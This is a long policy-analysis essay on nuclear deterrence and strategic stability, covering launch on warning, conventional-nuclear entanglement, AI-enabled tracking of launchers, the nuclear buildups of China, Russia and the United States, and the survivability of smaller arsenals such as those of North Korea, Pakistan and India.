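Fear of a surprise attack spirals between opponents when people act out of nervousness or depend on imperfect warning systems. A government that fears such an attack can order its officers to respond to weaker evidence. They will then miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms. This makes the country more dangerous to its opponent, which may loosen its own rules in response.

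Fear of being attacked can turn a small risk of war into a much larger one. Suppose each side in a crisis starts with a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half of the chance it sees on the other side. Each side's risk settles at 2 per cent. If each adds nine tenths instead, the risk settles at 10 per cent. Governments that expect to lose their weapons within minutes would probably react more strongly to each other's alerts than governments with secure submarines.

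### Why vulnerability might cause a war

A country with vulnerable nuclear weapons has several ways to avoid losing them, and most of them make a crisis more dangerous. It can prepare to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Michael Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI could make both measures more appealing by speeding up conventional war, since leaders might fear a defeat so fast that they had no time to consider a nuclear response.

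Launch on warning is safe only if somebody recognises a false alarm in time. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An officer who believed the country's missiles would not survive a first strike might have felt less able to wait.

Sending launchers and submarines out of their bases protects them without putting them closer to firing, but it can also provoke an attack. An opponent watching by satellite sees the same movements whether the crews are hiding or preparing to attack, and may decide that this is its last chance to destroy the launchers. Better surveillance could therefore make early dispersal more necessary and more provocative.

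### Why it might not

The optimists mainly argue that even a very good first strike would risk catastrophe. In the table's last row, the country that strikes first still loses five cities. A government would have to be quite sure war was coming before it accepted that loss, and in most crises it can hope the other side will back down.

Game theory gives this view some support. Robert Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) examines games in which striking first brings an advantage but neither side does so. A first-strike advantage is therefore not enough to make a crisis unstable. War must also seem likely enough, and a state that can still end the crisis by making concessions may prefer to do that.

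History also seems to support the optimists. Loss notes that no country has attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal, although American leaders discussed a first strike on the Soviet Union during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The historian Francis Gavin argues that early nuclear strategists misread the wars they were trying not to repeat. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) points out that Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise but followed months of American demands that both governments knew were likely to lead to war. Most historians now also think that governments chose war in 1914 for political reasons, not because mobilisation timetables forced them into it.

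Gavin's examples are good evidence that vulnerability does not lead to surprise attacks outside a crisis, but weaker evidence that it does not lead to pre-emptive strikes during one. Japan's leaders thought war was likely and saw an advantage in striking first, as first-strike theory would predict. Vulnerability may be harmless through decades of ordinary rivalry but still matter a great deal in a crisis where leaders no longer believe they can avoid war. Nuclear powers have had few crises that severe with each other, so the peaceful outcomes of those crises are weak evidence of how the next one would end.

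### Does superiority give bargaining power?

A government might want a counterforce advantage to bargain in a crisis, even if it never intended to attack. Schelling compared brinkmanship to two sides standing on a slope that gets steeper, where neither can tell exactly when it will slip. Each can frighten the other by taking another step down. The side that would suffer less from a fall should be willing to go further.

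Suppose a government values a disputed territory as highly as two of its cities. If it would lose 50 cities in a nuclear war, it should accept a risk of war of up to 4 per cent to keep the territory. If counterforce and missile defence would reduce its losses to ten cities, it should accept up to 20 per cent. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2019) explains that this could help the United States against China, because Washington would probably be less likely than Beijing to back down out of fear of escalation. She adds that China's awareness of this could itself be an advantage for the United States.

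Carl Builder took the argument further during the Cold War. *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities* (Builder 1978) argued that the United States needed a credible option to strike first, partly because of the imbalance in conventional forces. He thought such an option would deter conflict.

Real leaders may not make such fine distinctions. A president who expects to lose ten cities might be as frightened as one who expects to lose 50, and the weaker side may care much more about the territory. The advantage also works only if the risk of war is real. Gavin describes a memo Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis, which proposed using nuclear weapons mainly to show the Soviet Union that the risk was rising. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States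 then twelve, until one side decided to use its advantage for a first strike. A capability that gives a country leverage early in a crisis may therefore make the crisis uncontrollable later.

### When belief matters more than capability

Governments act on what they think a weapon can do, a point RAND made about AI after three workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers in May and June 2017. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track its opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that generate realistic fakes, expected the defender to be able to fool the tracking system.

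Geist and Lohn (2018) argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that the technology could be dangerous even if the disagreement was not settled, because a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They also suggest that a system that almost works might be worse than one that does. An attacker might trust it too much, and the defender might put its forces on hair-trigger alert even though many of its weapons would survive an attack.

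A small error in the attacker's beliefs can make a large difference to its decision. In the earlier example of 20 launchers, a 95 per cent success rate against each gave a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker's military wrongly believed that the rate was 99.9 per cent, it would tell the president that the chance was 98 per cent.

Horowitz expects people to trust AI too much at first, out of enthusiasm. After some failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and their expectations will match its performance only later. In an experiment he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

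A warning officer can make both mistakes, and so can an analyst who uses software to count launchers. Experience will correct these mistakes only slowly, because no state can rehearse a disarming strike. Years of success in finding launchers during exercises could even increase overconfidence, if the crews plan to hide differently in a war.

Fear of AI may also lead states to use AI more recklessly. Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second strike have little reason to put unreliable software into their nuclear systems, while countries that doubt theirs may accept more risk in return for speed. He cautions, however, that armed forces want their weapons to work, leaders want to keep control of them, and faster analysis of warning data could give people more time to think.

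### When a conventional war threatens nuclear weapons

A country can endanger its opponent's deterrent without planning a nuclear attack. *Entanglement* is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one can hit or threaten the other. Researchers at Carnegie apply the term to missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, shared bases and support, and conventional threats to nuclear command systems.

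James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, is most concerned about shared command systems. A satellite that warns of nuclear missiles may also help to detect conventional ones, so an opponent has a good military reason to destroy it in a conventional war. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear use:

- The victim fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and uses them first.
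- The victim mistakes the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.
- The victim wants to be able to limit damage in a nuclear war, and fears that it will lose the sensors and communications it needs for this unless it acts soon.

The last danger applies mainly to the United States. Acton does not think the United States could deprive Russia or China of a second strike. But American forces plan for damage limitation, and political leaders may not understand how badly that would probably work. They could escalate because they wrongly believe the United States has an advantage, just as China could escalate because it wrongly believes its own forces are vulnerable.

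The problem may grow as conventional weapons improve. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of long-range hypersonic gliders. Ballistic-missile warning radars would have difficulty detecting them, so Russia might rely on its early-warning satellites to detect their launch. The United States would then have a new reason to attack those satellites. If China adopted launch on warning, an attack on its warning sensors would also be more likely to make China fear losing its missiles.

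A war over Taiwan could lead the United States to attack Chinese submarines, missile bases and air defences for purely conventional reasons. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that Chinese leaders could reasonably take this as an attempt to destroy their deterrent, and might see limited nuclear use as the least bad response. Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, however, describes the risk of a conventional war turning nuclear as "not high in absolute terms".

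Chinese experts are less worried. The World (2019) reports that Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel interviewed 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community, who thought nuclear escalation very unlikely. They reasoned that if either country used a nuclear weapon, both would escalate quickly to avoid losing their arsenals, so neither would start. This reasoning is reassuring only until one side uses a nuclear weapon, because the fear of losing their arsenals would then give both sides a reason to escalate quickly.

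*Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, also published in *International Security*, replies directly to the pessimists. It examines use-or-lose pressure, accidental or unauthorised launch, and damage limitation, and calls the overall risk "extremely low". Both assessments may be correct for today's forces, but the risk would rise if conventional attacks began to destroy a large part of the Chinese deterrent.

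China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton warned in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that American forces hunting what they thought were conventional DF-26s could destroy nuclear ones by mistake. AI could help them find the missiles, but software that recognises the launcher in a satellite image cannot identify the warhead inside.

Suppose a country has 200 missile launchers, 50 of which carry nuclear warheads. If an attacker finds and destroys 10 per cent of all the launchers, it will destroy about five nuclear ones. If AI raises the rate to 60 per cent, it will destroy about 30, even though no one ordered an attack on nuclear forces. A faster campaign also gives officials less time to notice the losses and explain that they were unintended. The attacker could use its software to avoid units known to have nuclear weapons, but the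 defender might then move its conventional missiles next to those units.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks. The drones hit Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but which Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had a conventional military reason to attack part of a nuclear force. CSIS reports expert estimates that the drones damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers, a high share because so few were in working order before the attack.

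Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows it to consider nuclear use if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones struck its strategic bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day as planned, and within a week Russia launched large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, which it described as retaliation.

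The episode shows that a nuclear power can lose important nuclear-capable weapons to a conventional attack without escalating to nuclear war. But Russia was under almost no pressure to use its remaining weapons or lose them. It still had hundreds of land-based missiles and its submarines, which matter far more to its second strike than bombers do. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the raid with a disarming strike. If American drones had hit the same bases during a crisis, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether American missiles would come next.

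## How have China, Russia and the United States responded?

A government that begins to doubt its nuclear deterrent in peacetime has years to strengthen it. The table shows the main ways to do so and the danger each brings.

| Response | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | More of them survive the same attack | The rival may see preparations for a first strike and build more too |
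| Build more kinds of weapon | One breakthrough in detection cannot expose them all | The rival may mistake one kind for another in a war |
| Raise the alert level | Crews can disperse or fire sooner | Accidents and unauthorised launches become more likely |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the enemy's warheads land | A false alarm could start a war |
| Exotic delivery systems | They avoid existing missile defences | They bring new kinds of accident and provoke new programmes in reply |

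China is building more silo missiles and preparing to launch them on warning. If an attack destroys 95 per cent of a country's silo missiles, five survive from a force of 100 and 15 from a force of 300. Tripling the force therefore saves ten more missiles, and it takes years. Launching on warning could get nearly all the missiles out before they are hit, provided the warning system works and the government believes the warning.

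### How fast is China's arsenal growing?

According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. The table compares figures from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) with independent estimates from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

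| | Pentagon | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Low 600s through 2024 | About 620 in July 2026 |
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 550 | 475 |
| Missiles for those launchers | 400 | Over 300 |
| New silos that hold missiles | More than 100 | No widespread loading seen |

The two warhead counts confirm each other less than they seem to. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure only by adding up to 160 warheads for the new silos to the forces they can observe. They found no sign of large-scale missile loading at the silos in images from several commercial satellite companies, though China may have loaded missiles there unseen.

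The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620 in mid-2026, China would have to add about 85 a year until the end of 2030, compared with an average of 47 a year since 2019. Past American forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, about four times as many as the Pentagon counted even in 2020. That year the Pentagon expected the arsenal to double in a decade, but it roughly tripled in four years.

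China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. It would need new plutonium to build many more, and the two reactors that could supply it are behind schedule. The Pentagon's last three reports have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035.

### Why build silos?

Most of China's new launchers are in silos, the easiest kind to locate. China has built 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three desert fields and is adding 30 for an older liquid-fuelled type. *Raising the minimum* (Goldstein, 2022) notes that this baffled strategists, who have long regarded silos as the least survivable way to base a missile.

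Silos have some advantages for China. The new ones are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to target each one separately. Because conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them, the United States would probably have to use nuclear weapons to attack them.

The Pentagon thinks the missiles in these silos are "very likely intended" for what Chinese officers call an early warning counterstrike, which is similar to launch on warning. China had probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit by early 2025. They can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the alarm. In December 2024 Chinese crews practised the launch itself by firing several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

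If an American submarine's missiles took 14 minutes to arrive, an alert four minutes after launch would leave ten minutes for Chinese leaders to decide and for the crews to fire. They would have about 25 minutes if the missiles came from the continental United States.

China probably could not launch on warning on an ordinary day, because it stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi Jinping, who has purged the Rocket Force's commanders, would give the force many warheads in peacetime. They also see little evidence that China has given up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. They think the silos and satellites might simply help China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, without committing it to launch on warning. A larger force might also make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact.

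If China adopts launch on warning, its safeguards against false alarms will be very important. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China probably lacks the American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, although China has both satellites and radars. Chinese military researchers instead propose feeding all the data into one AI system that judges whether an attack is real.

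Suppose that in a crisis the satellites and the radars each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of reporting an attack that is not happening. The American rule requires both to report an attack, so the chance of a false alarm is one in a million. A fusion program, which combines data from the sensors, might bring the risk back towards one in 1,000 if it can report an attack with high confidence based on one bad signal. But fusion can also correct for noise in one sensor and keep working if another fails.

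Richter and Tom rely on published research, which may not reflect secret procedures, and they admit they cannot be confident. But other evidence supports their conclusion. A 2018 survey they cite, which covered 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real threat. In 2025 China's National Defense University praised a Rocket Force researcher for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Some Chinese experts are more cautious. A writer in the army's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, has warned that higher readiness in any major power makes false alarms more likely.

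### What do Chinese strategists fear?

Chinese writers worried about American conventional weapons before they worried about AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 2018 article by Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University, who argued that precision missiles and better information networks let a country threaten an opponent's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. A conventional attack of this kind would be especially hard for China to answer, because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

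AI appears in this literature mainly as something that would increase existing American advantages. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports a fear that AI-enabled surveillance could find land- and sea-based launchers for American missiles to destroy, while AI also improved missile defence. In 2021 the army's newspaper warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and attack launchers, command posts and early-warning systems, a result it called "unilaterally assured destruction".

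Other Chinese experts are sceptical, for reasons close to those of Western sceptics. A 2020 article summarised by the Jamestown Foundation argues that drones carry too little explosive to destroy hardened silos and have too short a range to hunt launchers in remote mountains. It also questions whether anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to track submarines. A scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations pays more attention to the threat at sea, because China's missile submarines are fewer and perform worse than those of the leading nuclear powers.

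American attacks on Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025 made these worries more concrete. Two days later, Chinese state television featured Qian Qihu, a military engineer whose team had developed a system to protect China's own underground nuclear sites from penetrating bombs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Promotes Iranian Coverage and Showcases Advanced Weapon Systems*. China reportedly has about 3,000 miles of tunnels for its nuclear forces. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a US Air Force think tank's assessment that the strikes may have caused wider concern about the Chinese deterrent. But Iran's sites were fixed and the Americans had studied them for years, so the attack is weak evidence that they could find missiles that move between tunnels.

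China is also working on ways to disable the sensors. The U.S. Department of Defense believes China is developing jammers specifically for synthetic aperture radar. China already has lasers that can dazzle or damage satellites, and missiles that can destroy those in low orbit.

### Why is China building so much?

Zhang argues that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on who its leaders considered the main enemy. After border clashes in 1969, that was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once the force could retaliate against Soviet cities, China stopped expanding it and stopped producing fissile material, even though it could barely retaliate against the United States. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary. In 2015–16 they set the scale of the new force, basing it mainly on their fear of American counterforce and missile defences.

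If these dates are right, fear of AI did not start China's nuclear build-up. The Chinese articles on AI and nuclear survivability that Yuan and the Jamestown Foundation cite date from 2019 or later. AI could still keep the build-up going by making Chinese leaders less sure how many weapons are enough.

Goldstein argues that China's buildup was mainly about Taiwan. In this account, Beijing feared that Washington might threaten a nuclear first strike to stop an attack on the island, and wanted an arsenal large enough to make that threat useless. Some American officials go further and expect China to use its arsenal to coerce its neighbours. Kristensen and colleagues think several motives probably played a part, including national prestige and a better balance between silos and mobile launchers. Military bureaucracy may also have contributed to the buildup. At the end of 2015 Xi made the missile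 force a full service, equal in status to the army and navy, which gave its officers more influence around the time that, according to Zhang, China was deciding how much to build.

These explanations are hard to separate by counting weapons. An arsenal that can survive an American first strike also makes it safer for China to start a conventional war over Taiwan, whatever the reason for building it. But they do lead to different predictions:

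- If survivability is the main motive, China should slow down once it is confident of retaliating, as it did in the 1980s, and speed up if American missile defences grow.
- If China wants leverage over Taiwan, it should acquire weapons suited to limited use in the region, practise with them, and make nuclear threats in a crisis.
- If the motive is status, China should aim for numbers close to the American ones even if its existing forces are secure, and show them off.
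- If bureaucratic momentum is responsible, building should continue even where the weapons have no clear use, and should falter when their sponsors lose power.

The evidence so far, especially the combination of silos with early warning, best fits the view that China wants a survivable deterrent, but that motive does not explain everything. The Pentagon believes that China is probably seeking warheads of less than ten kilotons. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 100 nuclear warheads for them. A country that only wanted to be sure of destroying American cities would need neither the small warheads nor the DF-26. The Pentagon says that China wants small warheads for limited counterstrikes, which would be consistent with no first use, but they would also be useful for coercion.

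There is less support for the other two explanations. China paraded new missiles in 2025 but has barely acknowledged its silo fields, which would be odd if it had built them for prestige. Construction continued after Xi removed the Rocket Force's two top leaders in 2023, so it evidently did not depend on them. Corruption did affect the quality of the work. American intelligence reported in 2024 that some silos had lids that did not open properly.

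China's aims may also have changed since 2015. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asks whether China still holds to its traditional, limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. Records of what Xi and his generals discussed would answer this better than satellite images can. Without those records, the most informative test would be to see whether China slows its nuclear build-up if the United States limits its missile defences, but nobody has tried this.

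### Russia's nuclear-powered weapons

Russia already had a large arsenal and launch on warning, so it has mostly improved its weapons instead of adding more. James Acton wrote in June 2025 that American government assessments showed no Russian build-up, although the Kremlin had threatened one in response to Golden Dome.

In March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented two nuclear-powered weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. It could fly low for a very long distance and approach from a direction that American radars do not cover. Poseidon is a torpedo that would travel under missile defences and attack a coast.

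Burevestnik had a poor record for years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 13 tests, only two of them partly successful. In August 2019 an explosion on the White Sea killed five Russian nuclear specialists, and American officials said it happened while a crew was recovering one of the missiles from the seabed. In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norway's intelligence service confirmed that a test had taken place. Days later Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon, which had then run on its reactor for the first time.

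Gerasimov's figures imply a speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, similar to an airliner's. A Poseidon travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would need more than four days to cover 10,000 kilometres. Such slow weapons are almost useless for a surprise attack on missiles, but Russia could still use them to retaliate after one.

Russia's new weapons insure it against missile defence better than against counterforce. In 2024 the researcher Decker Eveleth identified what appeared to be nine fixed launch pads for Burevestnik beside a warhead depot north of Moscow, and an attacker could destroy those as easily as silos. Poseidon is only as safe as the submarine that carries it. Russia's ordinary missiles can already overwhelm the existing American interceptors, so the new weapons would matter only if the United States built a much larger defence. Testing them endangers the crews involved, and the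 weapons alarm Washington. Within about a day of the Poseidon announcement, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing, citing other countries' programmes.

China has also tested an unusual delivery system, a weapon that flew around the world and released a hypersonic glider. The July 2021 flight covered about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. An operational version could approach the United States from the south, away from most US warning radars.

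### Does the United States need more warheads?

The United States has the most capable counterforce of any country, but its planners now worry that it is too small. Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, traces this worry to the US practice of targeting enemy nuclear weapons. These are the most numerous targets, so they largely determine how many warheads the United States needs. For decades China had so few nuclear weapons that planners could treat it as a "lesser included case" of a war with Russia. Some planners now want enough warheads to attack both countries at once.

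The United States would need 700 warheads for China's silos and another 648 to aim two at each of Russia's 324 long-range land-based missiles, even if the mobile ones stayed in garrison. That would leave about 420 of its 1,770 deployed warheads for submarine bases, airfields, command posts and all other targets. It could deploy roughly 1,000 more by putting stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers and reopening launch tubes it closed under New START.

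Acton opposes this because China and Russia would probably respond by expanding their own forces. Suppose China adds 100 silo missiles and the United States adds 200 warheads to cover them, two for each missile. If China then adds one missile for every four new American warheads, the buildup levels off after China has added a total of 200 missiles and the United States 400 warheads, but if China adds one for every two, the buildup never stops.

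He also doubts that the United States could win such a race. Its new Columbia-class submarines will not all be in service until about 2040, and its new silo missile, the Sentinel, may not be fully deployed until 2050. Sentinel's estimated cost has risen 81 per cent. Large increases beyond the first 1,000 warheads would probably have to wait until the early 2040s.

Supporters of a larger force reply that the world has changed since the United States decided how many weapons it needed. AEI's *To Deter and Assure* points out that the Obama administration set those requirements when it expected terrorism and proliferation to be the main dangers. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force told Congress that there are now several nuclear competitors at once, one of them expanding quickly (Gebara 2026). Many planners speak of a "two-nuclear-peer environment", a phrase that Weaver and Woolf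 (2024) use in their title. Kristensen and colleagues object to calling China a peer, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile. But if China kept most of them ready to fire, its deployed force would be close in size to that of the United States.

The moral argument for counterforce is that every enemy missile destroyed may save lives. A study group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory conceded that the remaining damage would still be unacceptable but thought it worth saving some people "even amidst catastrophe". Acton answers that an enemy who fears losing its missiles is more likely to use them, so the policy may cause more deaths than it prevents. The choice is further complicated because some officials in allied countries see credible counterforce as part of the American promise to defend them.

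Acton would aim only at conventional forces and the industries that support them, which the United States almost certainly targets already. This would require no more warheads than the United States has now. American forces might also stay out of the areas where Chinese and Russian missile launchers and submarines patrol during a crisis, though Acton concedes that this would make a conventional war harder to fight. The Atlantic Council proposes a compromise that would threaten military targets in some scenarios and cities in the most extreme ones. Others, according to another Atlantic Council paper, think the United States can finish its current modernisation programme before deciding.

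Launch on warning strengthens the case against expanding the American arsenal. Extra warheads would not limit damage if they hit empty silos, and they would give China another reason to fire early. Acton is less convincing on how China would react to a new targeting policy. Chinese planners cannot inspect American target lists, and the United States would still have its accurate missiles and surveillance satellites. Acton expects the planners to disbelieve the change at first and gradually accept it as the United States declines to match China's build-up. If Zhang is right about what drives that build-up, they will pay more attention to how many interceptors the United States puts into orbit.

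## Can small nuclear arsenals survive?

The six smaller nuclear powers have between 60 and 290 usable warheads each, and most have far less space to hide them in than Russia, China or the United States. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres and China about 9.6 million, so watching all of China would take about 80 times as many drones as watching all of North Korea.

Some of these countries also border an enemy. A ballistic missile on an efficient path takes about six minutes to fly 600 kilometres, a little less than the distance from Delhi to Islamabad. It takes a little over three minutes to cover the 195 kilometres from Seoul to Pyongyang, about as long as China's early-warning satellites need to alert a command centre. Pakistan and North Korea have no such satellites, and even if they did, their leaders would have almost no time to decide whether to launch. The two countries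 can hardly rely on launch on warning, so their weapons have to survive the attack.

Small navies keep few missile submarines at sea. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly trailing each submarine on patrol. The chance of trailing them all is one in ten if there is one submarine and one in 100 million if there are eight. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine of the same class would remove most of the larger navy's advantage.

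### North Korea

Kristensen and Korda put North Korea's arsenal at 60 warheads. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) gives a range of 60 to 100 and estimates that the country can make material for 7 to 18 more each year. Nearly all of these weapons depend on mobile launchers and the tunnels that shelter them.

South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has a plan called Kill Chain to destroy North Korea's launchers with precision missiles before they fire. A second plan is to attack the North's leaders. 38 North's article proposes upgrading these plans to an AI-driven "kill web", in which satellites and swarms of drones would recognise launchers automatically and pass their positions to weapons with almost no delay. That would help against a launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel, but much less against one that stays inside until its crew is ready to fire, or against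 a tunnel whose entrance nobody has found.

The plan to attack the leadership has probably had more effect on North Korea's policy so far. In May 2026 the South Korean government released the North's revised constitution. Under Article 89, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), Kim Jong Un commands the nuclear forces and "may" delegate authority to use them to a nuclear command organisation. According to 38 North's *The Leader Gets a Strong Constitution* (2026), this most likely publicises an arrangement that has existed for years.

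A 2022 law requires North Korea to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system, according to the translation in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*. Outsiders do not know whether a machine would launch the strike, officers would launch it under a standing order, or the law is mostly a threat.

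Delegating launch authority makes both retaliation and mistaken launches more likely. Suppose an attacker has an independent 80 per cent chance of killing or cutting off each person who can order a launch. If only Kim Jong Un can give the order, the chance of retaliation is 20 per cent. If five people can, it rises to 67 per cent. But if each of the five also has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. Kim also has reason to hesitate because an officer who can fire nuclear missiles without permission could threaten him.

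Analysts disagree about what North Korea learned from the war on Iran. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) stresses that enough of Iran's launchers and underground depots survived for it to keep firing, which would support North Korea's investment in tunnels. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* puts more weight on the launchers Iran lost. It says North Korea may spread its launchers across many more small bunkers and will probably acquire more launchers and decoys. It also notes that Pyongyang had not commented publicly, so both articles infer what North Korea ought to have learned.

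The same 38 North article notes that the United States spent about a month moving ships and aircraft to the Middle East before it attacked Iran. A similar build-up near Korea would give Kim weeks of warning instead of minutes, and launchers could leave their bases in that time. But American forces also gather for exercises, and South Korea might take the dispersal as preparation for an attack. The Korea Economic Institute worries that Kim may respond to Iran's defeat in the air by planning to use nuclear weapons earlier.

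North Korea is probably the easiest of the nine nuclear powers to disarm. It is small, its air defences are weak, and the United States has studied it for decades. If Lieber and Press are right that small, accurate warheads would cause little fallout there, an American president would also have fewer reasons to hold back. An attacker would still have to find nearly all of the launchers. The two campaigns against Iran, which is larger but has fewer mountains to dig into for its size, left many launchers intact.

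### India and Pakistan

India promised in 2003 not to use nuclear weapons first, but some analysts suspect it is moving towards a first-strike strategy against Pakistan. An article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, lists the evidence: more accurate missiles, missiles that carry several warheads, missile defences, radar satellites and better anti-submarine forces. Indian officials have also questioned the value of the no-first-use promise. The article calls this a gradual drift and does not claim that India has decided to seek a disarming strike.

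Most of these weapons could plausibly also be meant to deter China, which has a larger arsenal than India and is building missile defences. The Agni-V, the most advanced missile on the list, can fly more than 5,000 kilometres, much farther than India needs to reach any part of Pakistan. Radar satellites are useful in any war. But Pakistani planners still have to consider what India could do with these systems, whatever its reasons for acquiring them.

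India has too few nuclear warheads to destroy a dispersed Pakistani force with them alone. Kristensen and Korda count 126 land-based launchers in Pakistan. Aiming two warheads at each would take 252, but India has only 190 and needs some of those for China. India would therefore need conventional missiles for much of the attack, and these have to hit a launcher almost directly. The attack would be easier in peacetime, because many launchers share a garrison and Pakistan stores its warheads separately, but India would then have to know where all the warheads were.

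Storing warheads apart from missiles makes theft and unauthorised launch less likely. In a crisis, however, Pakistani crews must quickly collect the warheads, fit them to missiles and drive away, perhaps in view of Indian satellites. A government that fears losing the weapons during those hours has a reason to start this work early, or to keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime.

Pakistan is also moving part of its deterrent to sea. It has tested a nuclear-capable cruise missile designed for submarines, and on 30 April 2026 it commissioned the first of eight Hangor-class submarines, which could eventually carry the missile. These diesel-electric submarines can be very quiet at low speed, but they cannot outrun pursuers or stay submerged for months. India would still have to search for them in the Arabian Sea, as well as searching for missiles on Pakistan's roads.

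India's submarines give it some protection. S. Shrikumar, an Indian naval officer, argues in *The Sea Got Darker* that no nuclear power can be certain of sinking a rival's entire missile submarine fleet in a surprise attack. That is less reassuring for India than for a navy with several boats at sea, because India has three that may be operational and may at times have only one on patrol, or none.

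In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 10 May Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. They also hit the air base at Sargodha, near hills where Pakistan is thought to have nuclear storage tunnels. India denied attacking the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no radiation had leaked from any Pakistani nuclear facility. A ceasefire began the same day.

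The strikes showed that India could get conventional missiles through air defences to fixed sites near the centre of Pakistan's nuclear command. They did not test whether India could find launchers in the field, because it attacked runways and buildings at known locations. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, and neither did Russia after Ukraine attacked its bombers. But Russia could be sure that Ukraine was not about to disarm it, whereas Pakistani leaders had to judge within minutes whether missiles landing beside their nuclear headquarters were aimed at an air base or were the start of an attack on the command system.

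Three months later Pakistan announced a new army rocket force for conventional missiles. The force would let Pakistan retaliate for such strikes without using nuclear weapons, but it would also add missiles that either country could mistake for nuclear ones.

### Britain and France

Britain and France each have four missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea. One submarine carries enough warheads to devastate any country. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said in a speech on 2 March 2026 that one French submarine's firepower equals that of all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*).

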